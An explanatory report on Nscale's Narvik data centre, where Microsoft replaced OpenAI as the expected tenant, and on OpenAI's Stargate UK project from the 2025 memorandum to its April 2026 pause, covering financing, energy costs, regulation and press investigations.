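On 14 April 2026, days after OpenAI paused Stargate UK, Nscale (2026) announced that Microsoft would rent more than 30,000 additional GPUs at Narvik. The GPUs, from Nvidia's newer Rubin generation, should arrive in 2027.

Nscale presented the deal as growth and didn't mention OpenAI. Its chief executive, Josh Payne, talked about strong customer demand. Microsoft's Jon Tinter said the capacity would serve Microsoft's own customers as demand grew across Europe.

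Quartz, citing a CNBC source, reported that OpenAI had wanted to lease about half of the site's 230 megawatts but could not agree terms with Nscale, and that Microsoft then stepped in. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) also reported that the talks ended without an agreement.

OpenAI denied that it was leaving. "We are moving ahead with our plans in Norway," a spokesperson told CNBC and ITPro, adding that the company would work with Microsoft to get compute there, as it does elsewhere. OpenAI said getting the capacity through Microsoft made better use of their existing $250 billion contract. A separate lease with Nscale would have added a new cost when OpenAI was trying to look more careful about spending.

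Knobloch's *Microsoft takes over OpenAI data center in Norway* gives a slightly different version, in which an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was still examining an agreement on Norwegian capacity. The two statements are compatible if that agreement was with Microsoft. They suggest that OpenAI had decided how to get capacity in Narvik but had not yet booked any.

Neither side has explained publicly which terms were the problem. OpenAI blamed energy prices and regulation for the pause in Britain, but declined to tell ITPro whether they also mattered in Norway. Energy prices are an unlikely reason, since the site was chosen for its cheap power. The existing commitment to Microsoft is a better explanation. Knobloch notes that a month earlier Microsoft had also taken over a Texas project meant for OpenAI and Oracle.

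It is unclear whether OpenAI will run anything at Narvik. In April it expected to do so as a customer of Microsoft, but no public confirmation seems to have followed. In September, *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026) still called OpenAI a customer of the site. That probably repeats the original announcement, since no report describes a later contract between OpenAI and Nscale.

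### The site in late 2026

The Narvik site is still under construction, and the target of 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026 cannot be met. Fenstad reports that the contractor Hent has contracts for three buildings with a combined capacity of 100 megawatts. Work has started, and Hent plans to finish in 2027. The other 130 megawatts are less certain. Microsoft's two orders total more than 82,000 GPUs. If both stand, Microsoft alone will eventually rent most of the 100,000 once planned for Stargate Norway.

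Banks have been willing to lend against this. In May 2026 Nscale secured $790 million for Narvik from ABN AMRO, DNB, Nordea, SEB and Eksfin, the Norwegian state's export credit agency. The Norwegian state therefore helped finance the data centre, but only after Microsoft had replaced OpenAI as the expected tenant. The lenders may provide another $790 million for a further 115 megawatts but have not committed to it. This additional loan would come to about $7 million per megawatt, compared with $50 million per megawatt in the 2025 plan. The difference suggests that the loans pay for buildings and electrical equipment, and that Nscale has to finance most of the chips separately.

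In September the energy regulator NVE warned Nscale that it might fine the company for starting to build without the required analysis of how others could use the waste heat, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *NVE gir Nscale varsel om tvangsmulkt* (2026). Waste heat for local businesses had been one of the project's selling points in July 2025. Narvik's councillors have separately agreed to a study of seawater cooling for a data centre at nearby Bjerkvik, apparently the same project, according to Digi.no's *Ja til sjøvannskjøling av datasenter i Bjerkvik*. Nscale must show how the warmer water would affect marine life, and must replace a wood where local people walk and children play if construction damages it.

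### Why Narvik could do without OpenAI

The builders could manage without OpenAI because they already had 230 megawatts of grid capacity, which they could offer to another customer if OpenAI hesitated. When Microsoft signed, Aker advertised "secured grid capacity", which is scarce even in a region with surplus hydropower. Nscale wants to build a data centre of up to one gigawatt at Hemnes, further south, but the queue for power there is already full and someone would have to drop out first, according to *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland* (Valle, 2026). Nscale is also waiting for 140 megawatts at a second site in Narvik municipality.

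Seglsten (2026) reports in *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt* that Microsoft declined an option to more than double its contract with Nscale in Texas, and that it had already left Nscale's site at Loughton in England because the power would arrive late. Microsoft has not since withdrawn from Narvik. The comparison supports the view that power mattered more than the Stargate name, although Microsoft's contract at Narvik was also further along.

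The change of tenant leaves Norway with much the same questions about the reach of American law, because the machines will still be in the country and an American company will still rent them. The promise of priority access is more doubtful. Aker and Nscale made it when they expected to have surplus capacity, and Microsoft has since taken most of what they planned to install.

The larger remaining risk is Nscale. Rijo reports that it lost $1.02 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $140.6 million. By November it had $5.5 billion of debt and was telling investors that it would need more capital, according to Dina (2026), in *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*. Eastmoney's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年* (2026) reported on 4 December that the company had postponed its stock market listing to 2027, partly because of construction problems in Britain and Norway. The Norwegian problems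 may be those at Glomfjord. But Nscale will have to fund Narvik while also finding at least $30 billion for the data centres it has promised to its largest customer, Anthropic.

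## Stargate UK: from the 2025 memorandum to the 2026 pause

OpenAI also chose Nscale as its builder in Britain. It announced Stargate UK on 16 September 2025, the day before Microsoft signed its first agreement for Narvik, and paused the project on 9 April 2026. Nothing suggests that Nscale installed any GPUs for the project before the pause.

### The July 2025 memorandum

Britain's arrangement with OpenAI began with a memorandum of understanding between the company and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The UK government published the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) on 21 July. It is only about 500 words long and lists some shared aims before covering adoption, infrastructure and the exchange of technical information.

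The two sides agreed to look for ways to use advanced models in government and business. They wanted to help civil servants work more efficiently and citizens and small firms deal with public services. Possible areas included justice, defence and security, and education technology.

The infrastructure section is vaguer and contains no site, capacity, sum of money or date. OpenAI would work with DSIT "to identify potential routes" to the priorities in the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's January 2025 AI strategy. This "may include exploring" a role for OpenAI in AI Growth Zones, areas where the government offers data centres faster planning and power connections.

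The information exchange had a firmer basis because OpenAI already worked with the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced models. The two sides might add a programme for sharing technical information about what models can do and how they could be dangerous, as well as joint safety research and work on safeguards, none of which needs a data centre in Britain.

The memorandum ends with a statement that it is "voluntary, not legally binding", and it leaves future procurement decisions open. It does not commit OpenAI to building anything or the government to buying anything. The parties also said they supported "sovereign AI", which they defined as Britain continuing to drive critical research and taking an active part in developing the technology, without reference to who owns the machines.

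### What the three companies announced

Eight weeks later, during President Trump's state visit, the infrastructure section led to a named project. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) presents it as a partnership in which Nscale would expand its planned British capacity, Nvidia would provide access to its most advanced GPUs, and OpenAI would run its models on them. The partners expected to use several sites but named only one, Cobalt Park, a business park near Newcastle with existing data centres. The park was to be part of a new AI Growth Zone in the North East.

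OpenAI wanted the capacity for "specialist use cases where jurisdiction matters". Its examples were critical public services, regulated industries such as finance, research projects and national security partnerships. Ordinary ChatGPT users in the UK didn't need this capacity, and OpenAI already counted the country among its top five markets for paid subscribers.

OpenAI itself undertook to "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 GPUs in the first quarter of 2026, with the potential to reach 31,000 over time. As at Narvik, it expressed interest in renting them but named no price or duration.

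Public bodies described this in firmer terms. The UK government's *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs* said OpenAI would "take up to 8,000 GPUs" early the next year. North Tyneside Council's *North East AI Growth Zone taskforce launched* then dropped the "up to" and said 8,000 GPUs would be "deployed early next year, scaling to 31,000".

Nscale's own total also depended on OpenAI. Nscale (2025) announced an "overall commitment" of up to 58,640 GPUs in Britain, made up of 23,040 for Microsoft at Loughton in Essex, 4,600 for a cloud service run with Nvidia, and up to 31,000 for OpenAI. OpenAI's share was more than half of the total, but OpenAI had agreed only to explore taking it.

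### The size of the project

The companies did not give Stargate UK's size in megawatts, but the plans for Nscale's other sites allow an estimate. Narvik's plan of 230 megawatts for 100,000 GPUs works out to 2.3 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling and other equipment. Loughton's 50 megawatts for 23,040 GPUs works out to about 2.2. At the Narvik rate, 8,000 GPUs would need about 18 megawatts and 31,000 would need about 71. Even the larger figure is less than a third of the Narvik plan and about 7% of Stargate UAE.

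The first phase might have been small enough to fit into existing buildings. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK* puts Cobalt Park's data centre capacity at about 35 megawatts, although other customers presumably use some of that. The full project would have needed about twice the park's total capacity, which is one reason to spread it over several sites.

The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) notes that OpenAI never disclosed a total investment. At the $50 million per megawatt that Nscale and Aker budgeted for the first phase at Narvik, 8,000 GPUs would cost almost £700 million and 31,000 about £2.6 billion. RUSI's *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?* reports £11 billion for Nvidia's "AI factories" in Britain. If that sum covers the 120,000 GPUs Nvidia and its partners planned to deploy there, each costs about £92,000, including its share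 of the surrounding infrastructure, and Stargate UK would cost a similar £0.7 billion to £2.8 billion. Nscale would have had to raise most of this, since OpenAI was to be the tenant.

### £31 billion, £30 billion and £10 billion

Much larger sums than these circulated during the state visit, and people still associate them with Stargate UK. TechRadar's *OpenAI halts £31 billion Stargate UK project over rising energy costs*, for example, uses the total that technology companies pledged alongside the Tech Prosperity Deal, an agreement between Britain and the United States on AI, quantum computing and nuclear power.

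The UK government's *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery* breaks down the total. Microsoft pledged £22 billion, Google £5 billion, CoreWeave £1.5 billion and the software company Salesforce £1.4 billion. The British company AI Pathfinder pledged over £1 billion, the investment firm BlackRock £500 million and Scale AI £39 million. These pledges add up to £31.4 billion without an entry for Stargate UK, yet the government listed OpenAI among the companies behind the total. Microsoft's pledge includes the cost of running its British business, and Fortune (2025) describes the pledge as separate from Stargate UK.

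The £30 billion is a different figure, for "potential" private investment in the North East AI Growth Zone, and is explicitly separate from Stargate UK. It consists of £10 billion from the American investment firm Blackstone for a data centre campus at Blyth, and £20 billion that the government hoped to attract from partners it had not yet found. The government called Blackstone's money "already committed", but in the same press release the chairman of Blackstone Europe spoke of "projected investment".

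As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, therefore, no money was publicly committed to Stargate UK itself. Even building all of it would have cost only about a tenth of either headline figure.

### The pause

On 9 April 2026, OpenAI said it was pausing Stargate UK, nine days after the end of the quarter in which it was to explore renting 8,000 GPUs. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026), the company said it would continue to explore the project and go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" made long-term investment possible, but it set no date. The government called the decision disappointing and said it was still talking to the company.

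#### Energy prices

British industry pays some of the highest electricity prices in the developed world, more than four times those in Norway or the United States, according to The Next Web. Running all year, the first phase's 18 megawatts would use about 161 gigawatt-hours, so each extra penny per kilowatt-hour would add £1.6 million to the annual bill. If the price were, for illustration, 25 pence in Britain and a quarter of that in Norway, the bill would be about £40 million in Britain and £10 million in Norway.

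The extra £30 million a year is a serious cost. Over five years it comes to £150 million, about a fifth of what the chips and buildings would cost. At the rent Microsoft agreed to pay at Narvik, 8,000 GPUs would cost about £140 million a year, so the extra £30 million would again be about a fifth. A developer choosing between two otherwise equal sites would pick the cheaper one.

But OpenAI had proposed Stargate UK for customers who needed their data to stay under British jurisdiction, and cheap power in Norway is of no use to them. British electricity was already expensive when OpenAI announced the project, although the war in Iran may have made the outlook worse by April. Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* lists government support with electricity prices in eligible areas among the benefits of the zones, so the real gap at Cobalt Park could have been smaller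 than this estimate. Within a week, it also emerged that OpenAI had not signed for Narvik, where power is cheap. Energy was probably a real objection, but it is hard to believe that it was the decisive one.

#### Copyright and other regulation

OpenAI did not specify which regulation it meant. Most commentators assumed it meant copyright law, largely because of the timing. The government had wanted to let AI companies train models on copyrighted work unless the owners opted out. Most respondents to its consultation rejected the idea, and musicians including Elton John campaigned against it. In late March 2026, about two weeks before the pause, ministers backed away from the plan and postponed a decision, leaving AI companies without the exception they wanted.

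This was a setback for OpenAI, but it has little to do with the machines at Cobalt Park, because the dispute is about training models and OpenAI had advertised Stargate UK for running finished ones. The Next Web argues that equipment in Britain could still expose the company to stricter British rules. That is possible, though OpenAI already has staff and millions of users in the country. The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones told Computer Weekly that blaming regulation for the pause was "laughable", because the rest of Europe has similar copyright problems. He thought energy costs and overstretched global plans were more likely reasons.

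Bill McCluggage, a former deputy government chief information officer, suggested that the pause might also be a way to press ministers for clearer support. This would explain why OpenAI mentioned regulation without asking for anything specific. At the time of the state visit, RUSI had asked how so much American investment would affect British debates about regulation, tax and online harms.

#### OpenAI's own spending

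Bloomberg linked the pause to OpenAI's effort to rein in its spending before a stock market listing. McCluggage made the same point and called the pause "prudent positioning before committing to a multibillion-pound bet".

OpenAI had just closed a $122 billion funding round, so it was not short of cash. That April, it seems to have avoided signing new long leases with small landlords, both at Narvik and in Britain. This would explain both decisions, which neither energy prices nor copyright can.

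#### No promised customer

A lack of customers may have contributed to the pause as much as any other factor, though OpenAI did not mention it. Several of the intended users were public bodies, and most of the others were in regulated industries. In the memorandum, no department committed to pay for models run in Britain, and no purchase commitment seems to have followed.

Without a paying customer, OpenAI would have had to rent the GPUs first and look for users afterwards. It would also have had to bear the higher price of British power, which a ministry that badly wanted local capacity could have agreed to cover. The rent and the extra electricity cost together would have been perhaps £170 million a year, which a government could afford. Ministers may have offered something in private, but on the public evidence, tighter spending and the lack of a paying customer explain the pause better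 than the two reasons OpenAI gave.

### The Guardian's investigations

In July 2026 the Guardian reported, based on freedom of information requests, that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site for Stargate UK before the announcement. The Next Web summarises the findings in *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project* (2026). The site was presumably Cobalt Park, the only one the partners had named.

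Such requests cover only records held by public bodies. If OpenAI's staff visited Cobalt Park with Nscale or the park's owner, and no official came along, a council or ministry might have no record of the visit, so "apparently" is the right word. A tenant may also leave site inspections to its builder, and Nscale did have contact with local officials, since North Tyneside Council lists it as a member of the growth zone's taskforce.

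The finding is more significant given the lack of construction. When the taskforce began work in 2025, the council expected "spades" in the ground somewhere in the zone within weeks. In April 2026 Computer Weekly found no data centre construction at Cobalt Park and no planning application for any. The first 8,000 GPUs might not have needed new buildings, but the other 23,000 almost certainly would have.

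The Guardian had published a broader investigation in March, which found that the government had announced a £1.9 billion investment contract with Nscale that nobody had signed, and that official totals for AI investment relied on companies' own reports. DSIT replied that it was "not playing an active role in auditing these commitments". That answer damages the government more than the missing site visit damages OpenAI, because ministers had used the totals as evidence that their policy was working while the responsible department was not auditing them.

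### Loughton is a different project

For the March investigation, a Guardian reporter visited the Loughton site where Nscale planned to build a supercomputer for Microsoft, and found a working scaffolding yard. The site is about 250 miles from Cobalt Park, but later articles often treat it as the site of Stargate UK.

Plans for Loughton were much further along. Nscale said Microsoft had "entered a commitment" there for 23,040 GPUs, which would arrive in early 2027 and serve customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Nscale planned 50 megawatts at first and up to 90 later. It said it had bought the land, but the land records the Guardian checked in March still showed another company as the owner.

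Problems connecting to the electricity grid then delayed the project. In July 2026 The Next Web reported that the site could not be connected in time for its planned opening. By the end of September the delay had grown by years, judging by the headline of Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026). In October the Telegraph reported that Microsoft had pulled out. The newspaper gave no reason, according to *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale's UK data centre before IPO* (Dina, 2026), though Seglsten blames the delay in getting power. Microsoft did not comment. Nscale said that it remained committed to Loughton, was looking at other power sources and British locations, and had a strong relationship with Microsoft.

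The "London-wide grid issue" that Nscale blamed would not affect Newcastle, but the queue for grid connections is national. Requests grew from 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to 125 in June 2025, and data centres account for an estimated 75 of those, The Next Web reports. A developer can put up a building in 18 to 24 months and then wait three to eight years for a connection. Any expansion of Stargate UK beyond the existing supply at Cobalt Park could have had to join the same queue, even with a signed lease and cheap electricity.

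### Since the pause

As of early December 2026, OpenAI appears to have neither restarted nor cancelled Stargate UK. Nscale has been more active elsewhere, including in Portugal, where it is supplying 66,000 GPUs to a Microsoft campus.

The Tech Prosperity Deal, which accompanied the announcement, is also unfinished. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes it as only tentatively back in negotiation. Talks resumed in February, but the two governments still disagree about Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules. Andy Burnham, who has since replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, inherits both disputes. Stargate UK doesn't legally depend on the deal, though a settlement might ease some of the regulatory worries OpenAI mentioned.

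Nscale still had one British project going ahead in July. With Nvidia and the telecoms company BT, it plans up to 14 megawatts of sovereign AI capacity at three existing BT sites. The Next Web calls this a fraction of what Stargate UK had promised. It is a fraction of the full 31,000 GPUs, but about three-quarters the size of the 8,000 that OpenAI was to explore first.
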